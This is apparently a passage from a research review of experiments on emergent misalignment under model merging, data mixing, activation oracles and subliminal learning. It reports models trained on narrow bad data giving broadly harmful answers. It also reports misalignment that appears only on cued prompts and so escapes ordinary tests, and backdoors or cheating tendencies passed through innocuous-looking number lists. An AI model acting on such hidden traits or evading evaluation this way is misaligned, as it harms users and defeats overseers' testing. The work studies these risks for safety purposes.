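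## Experiments on merging behaviours that nobody trained for

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that was never a training target. These emergent behaviours may be harmful or useful, and scores on the trained tasks may not reveal them. Most merging experiments measure only the trained tasks, but researchers can also test emergent behaviours using two kinds of fine-tuned model: those that became broadly harmful after narrow training, and those that learned to uncover other models' secrets without practising that task.

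### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

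To measure the effect, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence minimum keeps garbled text from counting as misaligned. By this measure, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but 6 per cent of its answers to a broader set of 48 were. Rates from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

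Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They also found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a toxic character. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned.

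Edward Turner and colleagues then trained and released adapters for smaller open models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports as training data. These adapters are useful for studying merging because they were trained on different data but show the same unintended behaviour.

### How to measure what a merge keeps

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used the medical and financial adapters for two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave them four misaligned parents. For each parent they measured a trained behaviour (misaligned answers in the adapter's own field) and an emergent one (misaligned answers to general questions). They tested each behaviour with eight questions, matching the two sets as closely as possible. For instance, a general question from someone who feels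 bored became a question from someone who feels bored while waiting in a bank. The medical questions came with the adapters, and Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones before generating any answers.

They define retention as

retention = (score after merging − base model's score) / (parent's score − base model's score)

so it is 1 if the behaviour is intact and 0 if it is gone. The base models gave no misaligned answers, so here retention is simply the misalignment rate after merging divided by the rate before. The correction matters for yes-or-no tasks, on which a model that only guesses still scores 50 per cent.

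Zhou and Rodolà merged models by taking a weighted average of the misaligned parent's update and a partner's, except where they compared merge rules. In most of the experiments they first rescaled the partner's update to have the same norm as the misaligned parent's in each weight matrix, which they call norm-matching. Without it, a mixing weight of 0.3 could produce a slight change with one partner and an overwhelming one with another.

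### Merging two misaligned parents

The first test merged the medical and financial parents, which share a base model. The table compares the broad misalignment remaining after this merge to the result of merging a misaligned parent with a harmless adapter.

| Partner's mixing weight | Qwen, misaligned partner, % | Qwen, harmless partner, % | Llama, misaligned partner, % | Llama, harmless partner, % |
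| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 51 | 86 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Merges of two misaligned parents kept 83 to 96 per cent of the misaligned behaviour at every mixing weight. The variation within that range probably means little, because each figure comes from only about 480 answers. At a misalignment rate of 30 per cent, sampling error alone would be about 14 per cent of that rate in either direction.

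The columns also define 100 per cent differently. For two misaligned parents, it is the weighted average of their rates. For a harmless partner, it appears to be the misaligned parent's own rate, because Zhou and Rodolà define it that way in their dilution experiment, which has the same figure of 10 per cent at a weight of 0.4. Using the weighted average there too, with the harmless partner's rate at zero, would lower the standard and raise the Qwen figures to 87 per cent at a weight of 0.1, 53 per cent at 0.3 and 2 per cent at 0.5. So the choice of partner hardly mattered on Qwen at a weight of 0.1, but at an equal mix it still determined whether the merged model kept the behaviour.

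Averaging explains why the behaviour survives if both parents shift the model's internal signals in the same direction. Let the shifts be c + d₁ and c + d₂, where c is the part they have in common. If the effects of the updates add up and the partner's mixing weight is w, the merged model's shift is

c + (1 − w)d₁ + w·d₂

The common part stays at full strength whatever the mixing weight, while each parent's own part shrinks.

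There is good evidence that misaligned models have such a common part. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same internal direction. Nadaf measured the shifts that the three public adapters cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. The structure seems to predate the fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original model by comparing its signals when it was told that a speaker was reckless with its signals when told that the speaker was careful. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Blocking them in a model that was already misaligned removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment,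 either because the behaviour can also arise in other ways or because blocking works less well after training.

It is not quite enough for both parent models to show the same behaviour for it to survive merging. If they became misaligned through different internal changes, each might dilute the other's misalignment much as a harmless model would.

### Merging one misaligned parent with a harmless one

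Merging a misaligned model in equal parts with a model fine-tuned on harmless data leaves only 1 per cent of the emergent misalignment. If misalignment fell in proportion to the fine-tuning update, half of it would remain.

As the mixing weight rises, the trained behaviour lasts longer than the broad misalignment. At a weight of 0.4, the medical parent on Qwen kept 37 per cent of its bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours in four parents at seven mixing weights. The trained behaviour persisted more in 22 of the 28 cases, by a statistically significant margin, and there was no significant gap in the opposite direction. Most of the other cases were at a weight of 0.1, where little had changed yet, or at high weights, where both behaviours had nearly vanished. A merged model can therefore pass a test for broad misalignment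 and still show the narrow harmful behaviour its parent was trained on.

The size of the gap varies a lot between parents. The next table shows retention after mixing in an adapter of random numbers, which has learned nothing. (The mixing weight is 0.25 according to the table's rows in the paper and 0.5 according to its caption, but 0.25 fits the other results better.)

| Parent | Broad misalignment kept, % | Trained behaviour kept, % |
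| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama, financial | 60 | 68 |

The financial parents' behaviour persisted longer, and Qwen showed no real gap at this weight. On Llama, with two other harmless partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, the gap was significant in another 22 of 28 cases, again with no reversals.

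Zhou and Rodolà also merged without norm-matching, as most developers would. With the mathematics adapter, the gap remained significant at all five mixing weights they tried. With the retrieval adapter, which they describe as strongly aligning, a mixing weight of 0.1 removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. The misaligned parent still contributed 90 per cent of its update in that merge, so the retrieval adapter must have actively counteracted it. The retrieval adapter's effect had been more gradual when its update was scaled to the length of the misaligned parent's, so its natural size may partly explain why such a small weight was enough. A developer therefore can't infer a partner's influence from its mixing weight alone.

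### Why the unintended behaviour goes first

Averaging weakens whatever only one parent contributes, but this doesn't determine which of two behaviours in the same update fades first. Zhou and Rodolà attribute the order to the update storing the trained behaviour more redundantly than the untrained one. A simpler explanation may be that the rate of bad answers doesn't rise linearly with the strength of an update.

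Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise linearly with the strength of the update, from −5 to 1 on medical questions and from −7 to −1 on general ones. The full update adds 6 to both. At full strength, the rates of misaligned answers are 73 per cent on medical questions and 27 per cent on general ones. With 60 per cent of the update left, the log-odds are −1.4 and −3.4, and the rates fall to 20 and 3 per cent. Retention is 27 per cent for the medical answers and 12 per cent for the general ones. The emergent misalignment on general questions fades faster in this example only because it was less likely to begin with.

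Zhou and Rodolà checked that the order doesn't depend on the judge's thresholds. With other alignment and coherence thresholds, 19 to 22 of the 28 gaps were significant and none reversed. But this check doesn't rule out the curve in the example, which comes from the model's choice between answers, not from the judge's scale. Measuring the probabilities of fixed good and bad answers at each mixing weight would be a better test.

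The researchers ran pruning experiments to find where in the update the behaviours are. They kept part of a single parent's update, either the largest entries or an equal number chosen at random, and set the rest to zero.

| Entries kept | Qwen, emergent, % | Qwen, trained, % | Llama, emergent, % | Llama, trained, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest 75% | 82 | 94 | 115 | 105 |
| Largest 50% | 88 | 94 | 87 | 99 |
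| Largest 25% | 74 | 86 | 57 | 80 |
| Random 75% | 48 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| Random 50% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Random 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the emergent behaviour survives when three quarters of the entries are removed, as long as the largest remain, so it evidently does not depend on the many small entries. This extends the assumption behind TIES, which Yadav and colleagues had tested only on trained tasks, to at least one kind of behaviour that nobody trained for.

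The random rows are harder to interpret. Zhou and Rodolà take them, and a larger set of random subsets in which the trained behaviour always outlasted the emergent one, as evidence that the trained behaviour is more redundant. But keeping a random half of the entries also halves the update's average effect, unless the remaining entries are scaled up to compensate, and the paper mentions no such step. The results look much like those of shrinking the whole update, so the two experiments are probably two versions of the same test. Keeping a random half left 1 per cent of the broad misalignment on both models, as did an equal mix with a harmless partner. Keeping a random 60 per cent left at most about 10 per cent of the misalignment and, on Qwen, about 30 per cent of the trained behaviour. The corresponding figures at a mixing weight of 0.4 were 10 and 37 per cent.

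The comparison of merge rules supports this reading. DARE also drops entries at random but enlarges the ones it keeps, and it did about as well as a plain weighted merge. At a mixing weight of 0.1 for a harmless partner, the figures for Qwen were:

| Merge rule | Emergent, % | Trained, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 85 | 85 |
| DARE | 86 | 85 |
| Keeping the largest entries | 76 | 82 |
| DARE-TIES | 55 | 73 |
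| TIES | 48 | 66 |

The merging rules ranked in broadly the same order on Llama and at higher mixing weights, until the emergent behaviour fell to roughly zero under every rule at an equal mix. TIES is meant to protect what each parent learned, but it removed the most emergent behaviour. It also weakened the trained behaviour, so it doesn't remove the emergent behaviour selectively.

### How reliable the misalignment results are

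All of these rates depend on a language model's judgement of the answers. Zhou and Rodolà had a second language model, from another developer, score 621 of the answers, and the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One person scored 62 answers and agreed with the first model on 90 per cent of them, for a kappa of 0.80. The first model is therefore probably accurate enough to detect gaps of 20 or 30 points.

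The small number of questions is a more serious problem. The main dilution experiments used about 1,400 coherent answers per setting, all to the same eight questions. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so Nadaf treats each question, rather than each answer, as one observation. Zhou and Rodolà appear to have treated each answer as an observation when calculating their intervals. If so, the intervals show that the gap is real for these questions but are weaker evidence about others. The gap appears in two fields and two model families, which is more convincing than the number of significant cases.

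Surface features of the training data can also mislead. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that about 200 harmless training examples were enough to reverse the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code, which would fit with the misalignment being fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly quick recoveries, but attributed them largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Merging with a harmless partner might likewise change the length or style of the answers, but this can't explain the whole effect, because a partner made of random numbers produced the same gap.

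A merge may not have removed the behaviour even if the merged model shows it on only 1 per cent of general questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that diluting harmful training data with benign data can leave a model that looks safe in ordinary tests but is still broadly misaligned when a prompt resembles the harmful data. It is an open question whether diluting a fine-tuning update by merging has the same effect.

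The results may also differ for larger models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports misalignment rates of about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. If training has a stronger effect, more of that effect may remain after merging at the same mixing weight, as with the financial parent on Qwen. No one seems to have directly replicated Zhou and Rodolà's study yet, on models of any size.

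### An ability that appeared only in joint training

Emergent behaviour can be useful too. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the internal signals that pass from layer to layer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by training an adapter on a copy of the model they wanted to examine. To use it, they run the examined model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer. They write a question for the oracle with a placeholder for each recorded activation, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions, scaled to the same vector length. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

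Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on three kinds of task: yes-or-no questions about a text, questions about the hidden instructions given to an assistant, and predicting the words before or after a passage. All the training activations came from the original model, but the oracles could also uncover things that other researchers had trained into fine-tuned versions of it. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

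The variety of training tasks contributed to this. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total number of training examples at 400,000, an oracle trained on all three kinds of task did better on most measures than one trained on two. Oracles are still unreliable because they often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report a concept that other methods can still read from the activations.

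Zhou and Rodolà used two of the published oracles for Qwen3-8B as parents, one trained only on the yes-or-no questions and the other only on the hidden instructions. They compared merges of the two with an oracle trained jointly on both datasets. The emergent ability they tested was naming secret words, and they counted only the prompts for which the original model didn't already reveal the word.

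The joint oracle found 23.7 per cent of the secret words, while neither parent found more than 9.5 per cent. Zhou and Rodolà call the ability superadditive because the joint oracle found more than the two parents combined. Their merges, which included weighted sums with many mixing weights, task arithmetic and TIES, found between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent. The best merge found 53 per cent as many words as the joint oracle. It kept 84 per cent of the joint oracle's skill at yes-or-no questions, which one parent could already answer as well as the joint oracle.

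Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create such an ability. The best merge did slightly better than either parent, so it may have created a little of the ability, but it fell far short of the joint oracle.

### The geometry of the missing ability

To see why the merges fell short, Zhou and Rodolà tried to rebuild the joint oracle's update J from the parents' updates τ₁ and τ₂. They looked for the numbers α and β that make

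‖J − ατ₁ − βτ₂‖²

as small as possible. All combinations of τ₁ and τ₂ lie in one plane through the base model, and the best one is the point of that plane closest to J. The two parents' updates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. For exactly perpendicular updates, Pythagoras' theorem gives the share of J's squared length that the plane can capture:

captured share = cos²(J, τ₁) + cos²(J, τ₂)

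On Qwen3-8B this share was 37 per cent, which puts J at an angle of about 53 degrees to the plane. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the calculation on Gemma-2-9B and got 30 per cent, or about 57 degrees. Choosing separate values of α and β for each weight matrix raised the shares to only 40 and 33 per cent.

Zhou and Rodolà then tested what the remaining part of J does. When they added it alone to the base model, the model found none of the secret words. The model at the closest point in the parents' plane found 9.7 per cent. As they gradually added the remaining part to that point, the rate rose to the joint oracle's 23.7 per cent, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The remaining part is therefore useless by itself but effective when combined with the part within the plane. It is also not mainly in J's small entries. When they kept only the largest tenth of J's entries in each weight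 matrix, the remaining part kept 48 per cent of its squared length, compared with 38 per cent for the part within the plane.

This shows that the joint oracle needs something its parents' updates lack, but what lies outside the plane may not all belong to the emergent ability. Some of it may be particular to one training run, since two adapters that start from different random matrices can learn the same thing and still have nearly unrelated updates, as the comparison with Pulici and colleagues' Wikipedia adapters showed. A useful baseline would be to train a second joint oracle from a different random start and check how well it reconstructs the first.

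The geometric limit also applies to only some merge rules. A weighted sum stays in the parents' plane whatever the weights. TIES and DARE can leave it because they treat each entry separately, and averaging an adapter's two factors can leave it because of the cross terms. TIES did no better in this experiment, but that result comes from one merge and doesn't follow from the calculation.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, make a similar geometric argument about merging in general. When the mixing coefficients are positive and sum to 1, a merged model's weights always lie between those of its parents, so they use the merged model as the starting point for a random search that can go elsewhere. Even with its weights restricted this way, though, a merged model may be able to do something that neither parent can, because a network's output isn't a linear function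 of its weights.

### Other comparisons and a contrary finding

Nadaf compared the effects of joint training and merging on emergent misalignment. Nadaf trained one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 230,000 tokens, split equally between insecure code, bad medical advice, bad financial advice and bad sports advice. Nadaf also trained four adapters on one quarter of the data each, then added their updates together at full strength. The main measure was the increase in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to the original model.

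| Adapter | Rise for misaligned answers, nats | Rise in misaligned minus aligned answers, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training on harmful data | 128.2 | 44.4 |
| Merge of four harmful parents | 115.6 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on harmless data | 115.2 | 38.0 |

The four parents averaged 118 nats on the first measure, so their merge kept 98 per cent of that. This agrees with Zhou and Rodolà's result for misaligned parents but supports it only weakly, because joint training on harmless data raised the log-probability almost as much.

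Joint training beat the merge by 12.6 nats on the first measure, which Nadaf had chosen in advance. But fine-tuning also made the aligned answers more likely, and when Nadaf subtracted that rise, the merge was ahead by 9.2 nats. The jointly trained harmful adapter gave answers judged misaligned 26.9 per cent of the time and the harmless one 1.0 per cent, but the comparison with the merge depends on the log-probabilities rather than on judged answers. It is therefore unclear whether joint training creates extra misalignment that merging misses, as it did with the oracles' ability to find secret words.

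A merge might also bring back a behaviour that one parent had learned to suppress. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports this after merging an adapter trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions. The merged models wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt forbade it. This would be expected from dilution, because merging weakens the update that suppresses the behaviour. But the paper's main figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase, compares the medical-text adapter at full strength with the instruction adapter alone, and neither is a merged model.

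The best evidence that a merged model can do things that neither of its source models can comes from full models rather than adapters. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) used public versions of Llama-3-8B that other groups had trained further on finance, mathematics or Japanese. They merged the finance and mathematics models each with the base model, then merged the two results by task arithmetic. The final model averaged 38.9 on 18 financial tasks, compared with 36.5 and 27.4 for the two models that went into it. On average, it also scored 2 points higher than whichever of the two did better on each task.

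One question required the models to find the change between an earlier value of −$46 million in a company's report and a hypothetical investment of $20 million. The finance model took the wrong figure from the table, the mathematics model wrote about something else, and the merged model correctly answered 66. The merged model failed the next question, which the mathematics model had solved.

These results may be consistent with the oracle experiment. The financial question requires reading a table and subtracting, and each parent may have supplied one of those skills. Finding a secret word may not divide between the two oracle parents in that way. Ueda and colleagues tried nine settings for each merge and kept the one with the best benchmark score, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.

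The gain was also hard to predict. Merges of models with more similar weights beat their parents' average by more. But neither the distance nor the angle between the weights was significantly related to whether a merge would beat its better parent, though very distant pairs often did badly. Adding the Japanese model to the finance–mathematics merge lowered its average score to 37.8, and the result no longer beat the best model that went into it.

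## Experiments on traits that spread through mixed training data

Harmful examples make up some share of mixed training data, much as a harmful parent model has some weight in a merge. A model can also pick up a trait from data that looks harmless, if a model with that trait generated the data.

### How much harmful data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. When they mixed insecure code with secure code, mild misalignment on unrelated questions appeared at 75 per cent insecure code. When they mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct advice, misalignment appeared at 25 per cent wrong advice.

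The model had changed internally at much lower shares of bad data. At 5 per cent, the internal feature for a toxic character became substantially more active in both domains, while the behavioural tests still found no misaligned answers. This is consistent with an internal shift that grows steadily but produces too few misaligned answers to observe until it is large. A threshold measured from answers therefore depends partly on the test.

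Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar sweep on GPT-4o with data about code, finance, health and law. Misalignment became noticeable in finance, health and law only when at least about 75 per cent of the examples were wrong, and code had no effect at any share. They warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10 per cent, but their results on alignment don't support this. They also used the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, as their "100 per cent correct" model, so any harm from the fine-tuning itself looks like harm from the wrong examples.

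Much smaller shares of bad data may affect honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data and tested whether models trained on the mix contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1 per cent bad advice, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell by 25 per cent of its original value, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 8 per cent.

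Their second test, of deception, is less convincing. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9 per cent after training on clean data, 22.8 per cent with 2 per cent bad advice and 26.3 per cent with 20 per cent. The reported rates imply a test of about 180 questions, so the first increase is about seven answers and could easily be chance. Llama's rate went up and down as the share of bad advice increased. It was 21.1 per cent at a 5 per cent share, 30.6 per cent at 30 per cent and 26.7 per cent at 50 per cent.

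The content of the examples matters as well as their number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared training on bad financial, medical or sports advice alone with training on the same advice plus unrelated chat data. Misalignment depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the added chat data, which reduced it slightly at best.

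Harmless data also does not remove all harmful behaviours at the same rate. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 50 per cent harmless data to four harmful datasets. Randomly chosen harmless examples reduced broad misalignment only moderately, left the narrow harmful behaviour in place and made answers less coherent. Harmless examples worked better when misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. The narrow behaviour also outlasted the broad one in Zhou and Rodolà's merges.

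These studies used different questions, judges and training settings, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that all of these affect the measured rate. The studies don't establish a safe share that a developer could apply to another dataset.

### Misalignment that appears only on certain prompts

Most of these tests asked ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, shows how much such tests can miss. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. They then asked the models the usual eight questions, both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

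Asked plainly, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time at every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. With the formatting instruction, the rates were very different:

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, misaligned % | GPT-4.1, misaligned % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90 to 20 per cent hardly reduced its misalignment, and some remained even at 5 per cent. On individual questions, the misalignment rate was sometimes highest at an intermediate share, so testing only the two ends of the range could miss the worst case.

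The cue can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes, GPT-4o answered all the general questions safely. When a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time. These are two of three questions the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't represent an average. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness was no lower than before.

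The order of training matters too. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. When prompts included the formatting instruction, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below the 22.3 per cent from training on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code. Perhaps a model trained on both kinds of data together learns to tell them apart, whereas later harmless training mostly overwrites what came before. A merge has no such order, since each parent finishes its training separately.

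### Subliminal learning

In these experiments, a careful reader could find the harmful examples and remove them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. A model with some trait, the teacher, generates data unrelated to the trait. Another copy of the same base model, the student, trains on that data and acquires the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with these steps:

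1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as owls. This is the teacher.
2. Give the teacher short number sequences and have it continue them, 30,000 times.
3. Discard every continuation that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

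A control student trains on lists that the same model generated without the instruction, so any effect of training on numbers alone should appear in both students.

The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to actors and politicians. The largest effect was a preference for Donald Trump. The control student named him in about 0.06 per cent of answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen's students named the animal less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Continuations of chess openings also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

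Checking the data would not have helped much in detecting the teacher's preference for pandas. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists written by the teacher that preferred pandas from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but no single number in the lists indicated the preference.

More serious traits can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (a behaviour that a particular cue sets off), a tendency to cheat when acting as an agent, and better letter counting. The results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

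### Why a shared base model matters

For a teacher that is close to its base model, a short calculation explains why unrelated data can carry a trait. Let the base weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + τ. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by J(x)τ. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size s to reduce half the squared difference moves by

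step = s·J(x)ᵀJ(x)τ

The dot product of this step with the teacher's update is

τ·step = s·‖J(x)τ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's update, whatever the input is about, and it moves partly along that update whenever the two models' outputs differ. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) similarly describes Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument that, under suitable conditions, imitating a teacher moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

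If the student starts from a different model, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the square in the last formula disappears, so the dot product can be negative. Even with a shared base, the calculation doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait, because τ contains many changes and the step may reproduce others instead. Real students also take many steps and are trained on sampled, filtered answers instead of the teacher's full outputs.

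Tang and colleagues tested how much the student and teacher need to have in common. They used variants of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

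| What teacher and student share | Students above every control, % | Median rise, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same trained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Transfer was far more frequent and much stronger with a shared base model, but one wasn't strictly necessary. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, in 14 per cent of runs. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

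Developers often train small models on a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. When the student learned this way, sharing a base with the teacher was a less consistent advantage. The trait is also less hidden in this kind of data, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When the student learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding animal names sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it in one direction between Pythia models of different sizes.

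*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of which traits transfer. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal signals to shift its behaviour. Traits that such a vector could not induce, such as a love of raccoons, also did not spread through number lists. The vectors fitted data from the model they came from better than data from other models, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker.

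Fine-tuned copies of one base model are therefore the most likely to pass traits to one another through data, and they are also the models that developers merge.

### Limits of subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer depends on the adapter's rank and on the prompt. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It then mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the opening text that identifies the model. Without that prompt, the rate at rank 32 fell to 12.9 per cent.

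Nief and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, but the conclusion they drew from this in their title is too strong. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, observed it in Gemma-3-4B, although in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training. The dependence on the prompt is probably more important for testing, because a student can seem free of the trait when the tester leaves out the usual system prompt.

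### Harmless data that strengthens a trait

Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which the transfer nearly disappeared when 25 per cent of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But in Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, harmless data strengthened the transfer when a cue distinguished it from the rest.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had generated for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone didn't produce this result. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists came from the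 German-speaking model, and it was zero when none or all of them did. Removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the first 5,000 lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the student can't tell which one the trait belongs to. By default it attributes the trait to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. Lists without the name or the trait show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. In the model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

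L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

In this formula, n₁ is the number of examples from the teacher with the trait, n₂ is the number of harmless examples, and q is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, L is 3 per cent for the 5,000 lists alone and 76 per cent after adding 100,000 harmless ones. The formula gets the general shape right but not the details. For a dataset of fixed size with q = 1, it puts the peak at about half and half, not at 30 per cent.

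The effect also occurred with visible misbehaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheated on their grading criteria, always under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent for the original model. When harmless answers under an ordinary prompt replaced 80 per cent of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent, although the model was trained on only about 194 cheating answers instead of 970. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5 per cent. The rates under the cheating prompt are somewhat inflated because they come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest.

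All the language models in these experiments were small, and a large enough set of lists from the teacher sometimes transmitted the trait without any harmless data. The finding still matters to developers who train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one specialist has an unintended trait, that specialist's subject could act as the cue, and the other specialists' outputs could act as the contrasting harmless data. Testing a model trained only on that specialist's data might then not reveal the trait.

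### A 10 per cent share and a 10 per cent mixing weight

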